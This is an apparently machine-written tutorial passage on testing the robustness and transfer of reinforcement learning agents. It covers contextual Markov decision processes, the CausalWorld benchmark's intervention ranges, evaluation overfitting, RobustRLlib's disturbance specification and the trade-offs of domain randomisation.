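# Testing the robustness and transfer of reinforcement learning agents with interventions, curricula and domain randomisation

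## Why a score on the training environment says little about new conditions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Most of this research runs in simulators, where the researcher decides how heavy the objects are, how slippery the floor is and where the goal lies. A program can learn to perform its task perfectly under one set of conditions and fail when just one of them changes, and nobody will notice if the test uses the same conditions as the training.

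Researchers have therefore built benchmarks that test for this failure by changing the conditions, one or several at a time, and recording the effect on the score. The failure is still common. *RobustRLlib* (2026), which presents a library of 17 algorithms designed for robust or safe behaviour, reports tests across 273 configurations of disturbances and finds that substantial gaps remain.

### A robot hand and a block

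*CausalWorld* (Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) introduced a benchmark that includes a task in which a simulated robot with three fingers has to push a block across the floor to a marked goal. The *agent* is the program that controls the fingers. At each time step it receives an observation (the positions and speeds of the finger joints, the motion of the block, the time left) and sends back an action, a list of nine numbers that can, for instance, set a target position for each joint. The *policy*, usually written $\pi$, is the rule that turns observations into actions. It is usually a neural network, and learning consists of changing it.

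After each action the simulator also gives a *reward*. In the pushing task, the basic reward is the share of the goal's volume that the block fills, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect fit. An *episode* is one attempt, from the reset of the scene to the time limit, which is ten seconds for a single block. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode, often with a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count less.

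The standard mathematical description of such a problem is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function and a distribution over starting states. Each process describes one simulator with one set of physical constants. The mass of the block is implicit in the transition function, so studying what happens with a heavier block requires a description that includes mass as an explicit parameter.

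### The contextual Markov decision process

Hallak and colleagues proposed such a description in 2015, and Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to cover different conditions in training and testing. It adds a *context* $c$, the set of environment variables that distinguishes one version of the task from another. For the robot hand, $c$ might hold the block's mass, the friction of the floor, the colour of the block and the position of the goal. Other examples, from *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), are a robot's payload and the time it has for a decision. With $\mathcal{C}$ for the set of all contexts, the contextual Markov decision process is

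$$\mathcal{M} = \big(\mathcal{C}, \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \{T_c\}, \{R_c\}, \{\rho_c\}, p(c)\big).$$

The states $\mathcal{S}$ and actions $\mathcal{A}$ are the same in every context. The transition function $T_c$, the reward function $R_c$ and the distribution of starting states $\rho_c$ all depend on $c$, and in the version by Kirk and colleagues so does the function that maps states to observations. For any fixed value of $c$, the result is an ordinary Markov decision process. The simulator draws a context from the distribution $p(c)$ at the start of each episode. Under the strict definition, the context then stays fixed until the episode ends. *Before We Adapt* (2026) still keeps that condition and treats context as the long-term properties of an environment.

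The expected return of a policy in one context is

$$J(\pi, c) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t r_t \;\Big|\; \pi, c\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $H$ is the last step. In words: set the block's mass, the friction and the rest to the values in $c$, let the policy act until the time runs out, add up the discounted rewards, and average over whatever chance remains. Training and testing each have their own distribution over contexts, $p_{\text{train}}$ and $p_{\text{eval}}$. The learning algorithm pushes up the first of the following quantities, and the researcher would like to know the second:

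$$J_{\text{train}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_{\text{train}}}[J(\pi, c)], \qquad J_{\text{eval}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_{\text{eval}}}[J(\pi, c)].$$

Suppose that both distributions put all their probability on a single context $c_0$, the *nominal conditions*, meaning the default value of every variable. Both expressions then equal $J(\pi, c_0)$. Much of the field has tested its algorithms this way; Kirk and colleagues name the popular Atari games and the MuJoCo control tasks as benchmarks that evaluate a policy on exactly the environment it trained on. But $J(\pi, c_0)$ puts no constraint on $J(\pi, c)$ for any other $c$. For example, suppose two policies for the pushing task both fill 95% of the goal under nominal conditions. One reacts to the block's position, while the other repeats a fixed sequence of finger movements that happens to carry a block of this mass from this spot to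 this goal. Their scores differ once the block starts somewhere else.

Another choice is whether the agent can observe $c$. Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad (2024), in *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that carries loads. If it has a weight sensor, the policy can use the reading directly; if not, the policy has to work out the weight from how the robot moves. Simulators also allow the context to be available during training but not at test time. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2025), which uses this arrangement for racing cars, the agent must infer the context at test time, for example from the recent history of its actions and their effects. A policy with memory could do the same with the block, pushing harder if it is slow to move, without further training or any change to the network's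 weights.

### Ways of changing the conditions

An *intervention* sets an environment variable to a chosen value, overriding whatever would otherwise have determined it. Ahmed and colleagues use the notation of causal inference, in which do(block mass = 0.08) means that the experimenter set the block's mass to 0.08 rather than observing a block that already had that mass.

*Domain randomisation* sets environment variables at random during training, typically at each reset, so that the policy has to work under a range of conditions. Kirk and colleagues reason that, for robots trained in simulation and then used in the real world, a wide range of simulated contexts makes it more likely that the real context is close to one the policy was trained on.

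A *curriculum* is a rule that sets which training conditions the agent meets and in what order. It might start with goals right beside the block and move them farther away as the agent improves. In the notation above, $p_{\text{train}}$ then changes during training, but every context still comes from the permitted set.

### Robustness and transfer

A policy is *robust* if its performance holds when the conditions change, so testing robustness means comparing the same policy under the old and new conditions. The robot hand that learned to push a light block is robust to mass if it pushes a heavy one nearly as well. *Transfer* means that earlier learning helps on a new task, so testing it requires a comparison with an agent that lacks the earlier training. If the hand that learned to push now has to stack two blocks, transfer means that it does better, or learns faster, than a hand that starts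 from nothing. A policy can transfer without being robust. A pushing policy that fails on any heavier block might still be a useful starting point for a few more hours of training.

*Zero-shot* transfer applies a policy to new conditions without further training, while *few-shot* transfer allows some practice in them first. Ndir and colleagues give the example of a four-legged robot on unfamiliar ground, which can explore and refine its gait in the few-shot case but has only one attempt in the zero-shot case. They report that even agents trained specifically to adapt fast need many thousands of interactions at test time before they solve new tasks reliably.

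The terms "robustness" and "transfer" overlap in the literature. Kirk and colleagues use "zero-shot policy transfer" for any problem in which a policy trains on one set of contexts and is tested on another without more training, which includes much of what others call robustness. It is therefore safer to judge a result by what changed and whether the agent was allowed to learn from the change than by the label.

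### Inside and outside the training range

*CausalWorld* has two ranges for the block's mass, 0.015 to 0.045 and 0.045 to 0.1 in the simulator's units. If training contexts can come only from the first range, that range is the *training space*. A test with a block of mass 0.03 is then *in-distribution*, because that mass could have occurred in training, while a test at 0.08 is *out-of-distribution*. The *evaluation space*, the range from which test masses come, can be the same as the training space, overlap with it or lie entirely outside it.

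*Interpolation* and *extrapolation* differ slightly in meaning from in-distribution and out-of-distribution. As Ndir and colleagues use the terms, a test measures interpolation if its values were not in the training set but lie within the training limits, and extrapolation if they lie beyond those limits. The two pairs of terms are equivalent when training masses are spread evenly over the whole range, and *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) treats them as synonyms. They differ when the training range has a gap. If the agent trains on masses from 0.015 to 0.025 and from 0.035 to 0.045, a block of mass 0.03 is out-of-distribution because training could never have produced it, but the test still measures interpolation because 0.03 lies within the training limits.

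Kirk and colleagues point out that an out-of-distribution test set can be easier than the training set, so a policy that keeps its score there has not necessarily generalised.

Packer and colleagues introduced an early benchmark of this kind in 2018. According to *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), they modified six classic environments to expose several internal parameters, then trained and tested agents on different ranges of those parameters.

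### Evaluation overfitting

In supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, researchers routinely hold back part of the data for testing. Reinforcement learning researchers had no such practice when *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) introduced the term *evaluation overfitting*. It occurs when an algorithm does well in an evaluation but not across the conditions that the evaluation should represent. The paper's extreme example is Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. The best policy is well known, so a designer could write it into a program, present the program as a learning algorithm, and outperform every algorithm that actually learns.

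Few researchers would deliberately tailor a learning algorithm to its test environment, but Whiteson and colleagues worried that this happens gradually. A designer with a simulator can try any number of learning rates and state representations, and each trial adds a little knowledge about the one environment that will later serve as the test. They called this *environment overfitting*, because the learning algorithm itself becomes too specialised, not just a policy it produces. They accept specialisation when it suits the algorithm's purpose, as when a robot will only ever push one block. It becomes overfitting when the score is meant to represent performance in conditions that the test did not include.

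The researchers' remedy was to test agents on many environments sampled from a stated distribution. They applied it to tile coding, a method that divides the range of each state variable into cells and learns a value for each cell. Tile coding normally needs to know that range in advance. They compared a version with a fixed, very wide range against an adaptive version that stretches its cells as new values come in. Stretching is useless on one fixed environment because the designer can look up the range. So they made random variations of Mountain Car and two other classic tasks, tuned both versions on 25 variations of each task and tested them on 100 others. The adaptive version clearly beat the fixed one and roughly matched a "cheater" that received the correct range every time. The researchers admit that they designed the variations to favour the adaptive method, but the experiment shows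 that a test on one environment could not have found the difference.

Later work with deep neural networks showed that ordinary *data overfitting*, in which the policy memorises the particular situations it trained on, is a concern in reinforcement learning. Whiteson and colleagues had thought it was not much of one, since a simulator supplies unlimited fresh data. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 randomly generated mazes and tested them on unseen mazes from the same generator. Training reward reached the maximum in every case, but test reward varied widely, and the agents with only 10 training mazes did badly on all three types of maze. In a second experiment, the researchers flipped the sign of each object's reward at random, so that there was nothing general to learn. Agents with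 few training mazes still reached nearly the maximum reward on them, which they can only have done by memorising which objects gave positive reward in each maze.

The same paper cites a blunter example from the Atari games. Brute, a search procedure that optimises a fixed sequence of button presses without using the screen image, at one time outscored the best learning method on 45 of 55 games. The common countermeasure is to add randomness to the test, for instance by starting from a random position or sometimes repeating the agent's previous action. This disrupts a fixed sequence, but in the maze experiments it did not reliably prevent or even detect overfitting in the trained networks.

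How much variety a policy needs in training before it stops memorising depends on the task. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) varied the number of random seeds used in training. A seed fixes a run's random draws, so each one gave a different starting situation. For a simulated arm that throws a ball into a box, five seeds were enough for the policy to handle box positions it had not seen. When the scene had five boxes and the agent was told which one counted, the policy still overfitted with 100 seeds. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* found a sizeable gap between training and test performance in random mazes even after training on 20,000 levels. These tasks are small by present standards, but the results rule out a general rule for how many variations are enough.

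Researchers still test some larger models under nearly the same conditions they were trained in. LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks for vision-language-action models, large pretrained models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that LIBERO's test tasks have the same instructions, objects and backgrounds as its training tasks and differ only in tiny shifts of the starting positions. The paper tests three such models, which had learned by imitating recorded demonstrations and not by reinforcement learning. When the scenes were changed more substantially, success rates above 90% fell to zero in the worst cases. With the target object gone, a model still reached out and closed its gripper on the empty spot. When the objects were moved in one group of tasks, the model π0.5 still succeeded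 38% of the time, while OpenVLA and π0 scored zero. The standard test had hidden this difference because all three models scored near the top.

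## Building an environment whose variables can be set one by one

A researcher who wants to know which change breaks a policy needs an environment where one variable can change while the others stay fixed. Ahmed and colleagues designed CausalWorld, the benchmark behind the block-pushing example, to meet this requirement. Its named variables include masses, sizes, colours, friction values and starting positions. The user can set any of them, alone or together, between episodes or during one.

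### The robot, the tasks and the score

The simulated robot is a copy of the TriFinger, an open-source robot that costs about $5,000 to build. Ahmed and colleagues chose an existing robot so that researchers could test policies trained in simulation on the real machine. They admit that this aim partly conflicts with free control over the variables. A real robot can move a block to a new starting position, but researchers can't change the gravity in a laboratory.

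In every task, the robot has ten seconds per block to fill a given goal shape with blocks that start on the floor. CausalWorld has eight *task generators*, each of which produces one kind of goal shape. Three of them use a single block. In Pushing the goal lies on the floor, in Picking it floats in the air, and in Pick and Place a fixed barrier separates it from the block. The goal in Stacking2 is two blocks high, and Towers extends this to any number of blocks. Stacked Blocks produces wall-like structures, in which a small error low down can make the rest unstable. In Creative Stacked Blocks, the agent sees only the bottom and top levels of the goal and has to work out how to connect them. General drops blocks from above the floor and uses the heap they settle into as the goal.

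In all of these tasks, an action consists of nine numbers, and the user chooses whether they control the positions of the nine joints, the torques on them, the positions of the three fingertips, or changes in any of these. The simulator's low-level controller runs 250 times per second, and by default in CausalWorld's code the policy chooses a new action every ten steps, or 25 times per second.

The agent normally receives a *structured observation*, a list of numbers in a fixed order. According to the *Task distributions* page of CausalWorld's documentation, the list has 28 numbers for the time left and the state of the fingers, 17 for each block (type, size, position, orientation and velocities) and 11 for each part of the goal. Pushing one block therefore takes 56 numbers, and building a tower of five takes 168. A standard neural network has a fixed number of inputs, so a policy trained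 on one block cannot be applied unchanged to the five-block tower. In the alternative *pixel* mode, the agent receives six colour images of 128 by 128 pixels: three camera views of the current scene and three of the goal. The input size no longer depends on the number of blocks, but the policy has to extract everything it needs from about 295,000 numbers.

Neither mode includes the block's mass, the friction or the gravity, so an agent trained with random values of such variables has to cope with the whole range, as Ahmed and colleagues note. A policy without memory cannot compare earlier pushes, so it needs one way of pushing that works for both light and heavy blocks. The structured mode also leaves out colour, so a policy that uses it cannot react to a change of colour, and a perfect score for robustness to colour would be meaningless. Researchers can instead define their own observations,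 or have the simulator return the true values of all variables separately.

The basic reward from the pushing example, the share of the goal's volume that the blocks fill, is also CausalWorld's score for every task, under the name *fractional success*. If $G_j$ are the parts of the goal and $B_i$ the blocks, the score is

$$F = \frac{\sum_j \sum_i \mathrm{vol}(G_j \cap B_i)}{\sum_j \mathrm{vol}(G_j)}.$$

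The reward adds up the overlap between each block and each part of the goal, then divides by the goal's total volume. The same formula applies to a single cube and to a wall, without task-specific rules. An agent that has learned this reward on some shapes could in principle use it to build others. But equal scores on different tasks can represent very different achievements. For example, if the two blocks in Stacking2 are equal in size, a robot scores 0.5 for sliding one into the lower half of the goal and never lifting the other.

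CausalWorld's *Source code for causal_world.task_generators.base_task* also simplifies the geometry by computing the overlap from bounding boxes, each stored as two opposite corners, which cannot record a rotation. If a cube is centred on its goal but turned by 45 degrees, it covers about 83% of the goal. The upright box around it covers all of the goal, so this calculation would give a score of 1. The measure is therefore more reliable for position than for orientation.

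Users can replace the basic reward with a stricter one that is 1 when the blocks fill more than 90% of the goal and 0 otherwise. They can also add a *dense* reward, which gives the agent credit for progress before any block overlaps the goal. For pushing, Ahmed and colleagues reward the agent for moving its fingertips closer to the block, with a weight of 750, and for moving the block closer to the goal, with a weight of 250. The dense reward differs from task to task, so their own experiments did not rely on the option of a single reward for all tasks, though they still measured success the same way in each.

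### Two ranges for every variable

The two ranges for the block's mass have counterparts for the other variables. Ahmed and colleagues intend range A for training and in-distribution tests, and range B for out-of-distribution tests. Four of the variables look like this:

| Variable | Range A | Range B |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity (vertical acceleration, m/s²) | −10 to −7 | −7 to −4 |
| Floor friction | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
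| Block mass | 0.015 to 0.045 | 0.045 to 0.1 |
| Block size (each side, m) | 0.055 to 0.075 | 0.075 to 0.095 |

Writing $A_i$ and $B_i$ for the two ranges of variable $i$, the usual training space is the product

$$A_1 \times A_2 \times \dots \times A_n,$$

which means that every variable takes a value from its own range A. To test whether a policy copes with unfamiliar masses, the researcher swaps one factor and leaves the rest alone. If mass is variable $i$, the evaluation space becomes

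$$A_1 \times \dots \times A_{i-1} \times B_i \times A_{i+1} \times \dots \times A_n.$$

A drop in the score can then come only from the change in mass. Swapping all the factors gives $B_1 \times B_2 \times \dots \times B_n$, which tests the policy on unfamiliar values of every factor at once but does not show which factors lowered the score. The older style of benchmark is a special case in which training and testing use the same space and only the starting positions of the robot and the objects change.

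The benchmark paper's table lists 14 variables. Setting each one to A or B gives $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ evaluation spaces, only 14 of which differ from the training space in exactly one variable. Single-variable tests are easy to interpret, but they miss nearly all the combinations, including those in which two changes that are harmless alone are harmful together.

The two ranges are also adjacent, so a block of mass 0.046 counts as out-of-distribution even though it is almost identical to one of 0.045, which the agent may have pushed many times. An average over range B mixes such cases with blocks more than twice as heavy as any in training.

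A test can also set every variable outside its training range and still leave the quantity that matters for pushing close to its training values, because the changes can offset each other. In the textbook model of friction, the force needed to keep a block sliding is the product of friction coefficient, mass and gravitational acceleration. With the floor's friction value as the coefficient, this product runs from about 0.03 to 0.27 in range A and from about 0.11 to 0.56 in range B. A block of mass 0.05 on a floor with friction 0.65, under gravity of −5, has all three values outside the training ranges, but the force needed is about 0.16, near the middle of what the agent met in training.

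The ranges depend partly on each other. A block's centre can be no lower than half the block's height, so changing its size also changes its permitted positions. A task generator can also suppress an intervention that would produce a goal outside its family, such as a floating goal in Pushing.

Anyone reproducing results with CausalWorld's published code should print the variable ranges before using them. In the base class, which holds the functions that the task generators share, the ranges for friction, mass and size match the paper, but the colour ranges for blocks and floor are reversed. The class sets no range for gravity, so unless a task adds one, a user who randomises "all variables" will train and test at the default gravity of −9.81.

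### Setting a value and observing it

In CausalWorld's code, an intervention is a single call to `do_intervention`. The function takes a list of variables with their new values, checks by default whether the values are allowed, applies them, and returns the new observation and a flag for success or failure. Researchers were changing parameters long before CausalWorld, so it is fair to ask what the vocabulary of causal inference adds.

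Ahmed and colleagues describe the simulator as a *structural causal model*. In such a model every variable $X_i$ is the output of a function,

$$X_i = f_i(\mathrm{pa}_i, U_i),$$

where $\mathrm{pa}_i$, the *parents*, are the variables that directly cause $X_i$, and $U_i$ is random noise, independent of the noise in all other variables. The block's position at the next time step has its present position, its mass and the positions of the fingers among its causes. Gravity has no parents. An intervention replaces the function of one variable and leaves all the other functions as they were. In the simplest case the replacement is a constant, such as 0.08 for the block's mass.

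Observing a value works differently. It leaves all the functions in place and narrows attention to the episodes in which the variable happened to have that value. A standard result connects the two:

$$p(\text{rest} \mid X = x) = \frac{p(x \mid \mathrm{pa}_X)}{p(x)} \; p(\text{rest} \mid do(X = x)).$$

Here "rest" is everything else in the model. The fraction compares how likely the value $x$ is under particular causes with how likely it is overall. If $X$ has no parents, the numerator and denominator are the same, so the fraction is 1 and setting $X$ gives the same predictions as observing it. Intervening on gravity, for example, just means changing a parameter. If a simulator draws gravity at random for each of a million episodes, the episodes in which it came out near −5 will show the same average behaviour as new episodes with gravity set to −5.

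The block's position, by contrast, has causes. Suppose half of all episodes use a light block and half a heavy one, and that after five seconds a policy has brought the light block to the goal in 90% of its episodes and the heavy one in 30%. A block observed at the goal at that point is probably light, because light blocks get there 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 times as often as blocks overall, which raises the probability from 50% to 75%. But if the experimenter picks up the block and puts it on the goal, its position carries no information about its weight, and the probability stays at 50%. The robot also probably has a finger next to a block it has pushed to the goal, but may not have one next to a block the experimenter placed there.

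Recorded episodes can give a biased picture of how well a policy recovers when the block is far from the goal. Late in an episode, the moments when the block is far away are mostly ones where the policy has already failed, perhaps because the block was heavy or had slipped out of reach. Judging from these moments would make recovery look harder than it is. Setting the block's position directly, with everything else drawn as usual, avoids this bias.

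A variable that has no causes in the simulator can still acquire one from the way the experiment is run. If a curriculum introduces heavy blocks only when the agent is doing well, the agent's skill becomes a cause of the mass. Heavy blocks then appear in the training log mostly with a skilled agent, so they look easier to push than they are. Freezing the policy after training and then setting the mass independently fixes this.

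Interventions in a simulator can also separate variables that are linked in reality. CausalWorld treats a block's size and mass as independent. Lengthening the sides from 0.055 to 0.095 makes the volume about five times as large, so if the mass stays the same, the density falls to about a fifth. This isolates the effect of size, but a policy that passes the test may still fail on a larger wooden block, which would also be heavier.

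Ahmed and colleagues also use the causal description to work out how a good agent should respond to each change. A change in a block's colour does not affect the physics, so the agent's actions should stay the same. A change in mass does affect the physics, so the agent should push differently and still reach the same score. A change of goal alters the reward as well, and the agent should aim for the new place. They consider an agent to generalise well if it performs equally well after an intervention. This criterion is demanding because some changes make a task harder for any policy. A lower score on heavier blocks could reflect the limits of the motors as well as the policy.

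They also hope that training with many interventions will help agents separate relations that always hold from coincidences of one setting. If every block in training is red, an agent with a camera might learn to follow red things. Varying the colour breaks the link between blocks and red. This is plausible, but their experiments do not test whether an agent learns the causal structure. They train three standard algorithms that have no component for learning a causal model.

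### Why other benchmarks make similarity hard to measure

Meta-World and RLBench are two well-known collections of simulated manipulation tasks. Ahmed and colleagues object that people designed the variations in such collections by hand, without a common set of parameters. Opening a door and opening a drawer, for example, both involve pulling a handle, but no number measures how different the two tasks are. If a policy masters doors but fails on drawers, it is hard to tell whether the shape of the handle, the direction of movement or something else caused the failure.

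Procedural generation, in which a program creates new levels, supplies far more variety. CoinRun, the platform game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, for example, is suited to testing how well an agent does on unseen levels, because its generator can produce as many as the test needs. But if a random seed selects the level, seeds 17 and 18 need not give similar levels. Such a benchmark can show a gap between training and test scores without showing which feature of the levels causes it.

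In CausalWorld, by contrast, a user can turn one environment into another by changing its variables in small steps. Values of the same variable can be ordered by their distance from the training range, so a block of mass 0.06 is closer to that range than one of 0.09. But there is no common scale for comparing changes in different variables. The table of ranges does not establish whether an extra 0.04 of mass is a larger change than an extra 0.2 of friction, so if a policy loses more performance on range B of mass than on range B of friction, that does not show it is more sensitive to mass.

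Ahmed and colleagues compare eight benchmarks on ten properties, and only CausalWorld has all ten. They chose the properties themselves, so the comparison mostly shows what they set out to build. The properties do not include breadth of skills, and a benchmark with doors, drawers and tools covers skills that one with blocks does not.

### A general way to specify a disturbance

Changes to masses, colours and goals cover only part of what can go wrong with a robot. CausalWorld's table has no variables for noisy sensors, weak motors or late commands. *RobustRLlib* offers a more general scheme that sorts disturbances into six *shift sources*, according to where they enter the loop between agent and environment. The examples below come from the library's own tests.

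| Shift source | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | How the environment responds to an action | The mass of an object, multiplied by a factor from 0.11 to 3.8 |
| Observation | The information that reaches the policy | Random noise, a tenth as large as each reading's normal spread |
| Action | The command that reaches the motors | An extra 0.05 on every motor command |
| Reward | The feedback for learning, or the cost used to judge safety | Random noise in the reward during training |
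| Timing | The moment when an observation arrives or an action takes effect | A delay of one control step, or 8 milliseconds |
| Scene | Appearance, or the place of objects and goals | A goal 0.25 metres from its usual place |

The library's names for the last two are latency and semantic shift. Unlike the others, a reward disturbance can affect the agent's actions only through training, because the reward has no influence once the policy stops changing. The library therefore applies reward disturbances during learning and then tests the agent under nominal conditions.

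The boundaries between sources are partly conventional. The library classifies a blurred camera image as a change of scene, although an engineer might well call it a sensor fault. It also classifies moving an object or a goal as a change of scene, though this can alter the dynamics and the reward too. Two benchmarks can therefore both report robustness to "observation shifts" after testing different things.

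For this reason the full specification of a disturbance matters more than its category. *RobustRLlib* describes each one by a tuple with seven entries:

$$(\text{source},\ \text{factor},\ \text{mode},\ \text{magnitude},\ \text{resampling rule},\ \text{schedule},\ \text{seed}).$$

The *factor* is the quantity being disturbed, such as mass or gravity. The *mode* is how the disturbance arises. A *parametric* disturbance applies a specified value, a *stochastic* one draws values at random, and an *adversarial* one searches for a change that worsens the policy's performance. The *magnitude* is the distance from nominal conditions in natural units. The *resampling rule* sets whether the value changes at every step, changes at every episode or stays fixed. An optional *schedule* varies the strength over time, such as by gradually weakening a motor over 1,000 steps. The *seed* makes the random draws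 repeatable. Each filled-in tuple is one configuration, which the library counts as one test.

The table below uses block mass as an example. The middle column gives the object-mass settings for Pusher, one of the library's tasks, in which a simulated arm pushes an object to a goal. The right-hand column shows the CausalWorld test do(block mass = 0.08) in the same form.

| Entry | Random mass in Pusher | Fixed mass in CausalWorld |
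|---|---|---|
| Source | Dynamics | Dynamics |
| Factor | Object mass | Block mass |
| Mode | Stochastic | Parametric |
| Magnitude | Nominal mass × 0.11 to 3.8, log-uniform | 0.08 |
| Resampling rule | Once per episode | Fixed |
| Schedule | None | None |
| Seed | 7 (any recorded number will do) | Not needed |

The word "log-uniform" makes a large difference here. It means that the logarithm of the multiplier is uniform, so that equal ratios have equal probability: doubling the mass is as likely as halving it. If $m_0$ is the nominal mass, the simulator computes

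$$m = m_0\, e^{u}, \qquad u \sim \text{Uniform}(\ln 0.11,\ \ln 3.8).$$

About 62% of the objects then come out lighter than normal, compared with only 24% under an ordinary uniform draw between the same limits. If a paper reports only the limits, 0.11 and 3.8, readers can't tell which of these two quite different tests it used.

All the modes fit the causal definition of an intervention, which allows a variable's function to be replaced with any other. A parametric disturbance replaces it with a constant, and a stochastic one replaces it with a random draw. An adversarial disturbance replaces it with a function that depends on the policy, so the policy becomes a new cause of the variable. Two policies in the same adversarial test can therefore face different conditions, each designed to exploit that policy's weaknesses. Their scores compare how well each withstands its own attack, rather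 than how well each handles the same heavy block.

The library combines disturbances by applying a list of tuples in a stated order, and it gives each tuple its own stream of random numbers. A researcher can then exactly repeat a test with a heavier object, a noisy sensor and a delayed command.

The tuple does not record which values the policy was trained on. CausalWorld's two ranges serve that purpose. An object at 1.2 times its normal mass may be within the training range of a policy trained on random masses, but outside that of a policy trained on a single mass. *RobustRLlib* gives the training values separately for its tests on a simulated humanoid robot. Training multiplies the masses of the robot's parts by factors between 0.7 and 1.3, and the test uses 1.5. Training friction lies between 0.2 and 1.1, and the test uses 0.1.

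## Domain randomisation: what it optimises, what it costs and which factors matter

Domain randomisation is the usual way to prepare a robot trained in simulation for masses and friction values that nobody has measured exactly. It takes little programming, but choosing the ranges for these values is harder, because too wide a range can make the policy worse at the original task.

### The procedure and its objective

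Before training starts, the researcher picks the variables to randomise and a range for each. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, describe the usual preparation: engineers build and calibrate a simulator that resembles the real system, so that ranges around its values are likely to cover reality. At each reset, the simulator draws a new context from these ranges, and over many episodes the learning algorithm changes the policy to raise the average return:

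$$\pi_{\text{DR}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_{\text{train}}}\big[J(\pi, c)\big].$$

Domain randomisation optimises for the policy with the highest training return $J_{\text{train}}$, defined earlier. It differs from ordinary training only in the distribution $p_{\text{train}}$, so it works with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

Because the objective is an average over contexts, failure in a few of them lowers it only slightly. A policy with a return of 100 in 95% of contexts and 0 in the rest averages 95, so it scores higher than a policy with a return of 94 in every context. Worst-case training would reverse this ranking, because it compares the policies' lowest returns, which are 0 and 94.

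Domain randomisation began with images. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) credits Tobin and colleagues (2017) with proposing that random textures, lighting and camera settings let a network trained on simulated images guide a real robot's grasps without further training. A year earlier, Sadeghi and Levine had trained a vision-based controller for a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, using only rendered scenes with heavily randomised settings. Peng and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to physics under the name *dynamics randomisation*. In the same year, OpenAI combined visual and dynamics randomisation for a robot hand that turns objects in its fingers, varying friction as well as the objects' appearance.

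### A worked example: force and mass

Suppose a policy has to push blocks on a frictionless floor so that each accelerates at exactly 1 unit. The right force $f$ then equals the block's mass $m$. Let the loss be $(f - m)^2$, and suppose that the nominal mass is 1 but that the test uses masses spread evenly between 1 and 3. The policy cannot observe the mass, so it applies the same force to every block. The test masses have a mean of 2 and a variance of 1/3, which gives an average loss of

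$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f - m)^2\big] = (f - 2)^2 + \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

| Policy | Force | Loss at mass 1 | Average loss, masses 1 to 3 | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at mass 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.33 | 4 |
| Trained on masses 1 to 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Knows the mass | $m$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Randomisation cuts the average loss by three quarters, but the policy now pushes the nominal block twice as hard as it should. More training cannot fix this, because a force of 2 is the best single choice for the range.

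The loss on the nominal block grows with the square of the width of the training range. If training masses run from 1 to $1 + w$, the best single force is $1 + w/2$ and this loss is $w^2/4$. With masses from 1 to 5, for example, the policy pushes with a force of 3 and the loss is 4.

The position of the range matters too. With masses from 0.5 to 1.5, the best force is 1, the same as without randomisation, because with this loss a policy that uses a single force learns only the average mass.

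Real tasks seldom have such a symmetrical loss. A grip that is slightly too firm usually does little harm, while one that is slightly too weak drops the object. Suppose the loss is proportional to the error, and each unit of missing force adds three times as much loss as a unit of excess force. The best single force is then the one that is enough for 75% of the blocks. For masses from 0.5 to 1.5 that force is 1.25, so the policy pushes the nominal block 25% too hard even though the range is centred on it. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes this effect in robots, where a policy optimised across widely different dynamics may favour actions that are safe over the whole range and behave conservatively even on the nominal robot.

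A policy can avoid most of this loss if it can determine the block's mass. A weight sensor would reduce the loss to 0, and memory can do almost as well. Suppose an episode consists of 100 pushes of the same block. A policy without memory applies a force of 2 every time, and its average loss is 33.3 per push. A policy with memory can also start with a force of 2, measure the acceleration, divide the force by it to get the mass, and apply the correct force in the other 99 pushes. Its average loss is 0.33 per push. With noisy measurements, it would need several pushes to estimate the mass, but in a long episode these would still add little to the average loss.

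For this reason, researchers often train policies under domain randomisation as recurrent networks, which carry information from one time step to the next. *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (2023) instead gives the policy a history of past states and actions, since the policy does not receive the physical parameters directly.

### What the theory proves and assumes

Chen and colleagues turned this argument about memory into a theorem. They assume that the simulator can produce $M$ versions of the environment and that one of them, with context $c^*$, matches reality exactly. The loss from not knowing which one is the *sim-to-real gap*,

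$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi', c^*) - J(\pi, c^*),$$

the difference between the best possible return in the real environment and the return of the policy $\pi$. Each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, without discounting, so the gap can be at most the number of steps, $H$. They also assume that training succeeds completely and finds the best policy with memory for an even mixture of the $M$ versions.

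The proof starts from a hand-made policy that loses at most $C$ in every version. The randomised policy has the best average return, so its average loss is also at most $C$, and its losses over all $M$ versions add up to at most $MC$. No loss can be negative, because no policy beats the best one for that version. The loss in any single version, including the real one, is therefore at most $MC$. The factor $M$ appears because optimising an average allows the whole loss to fall on one version.

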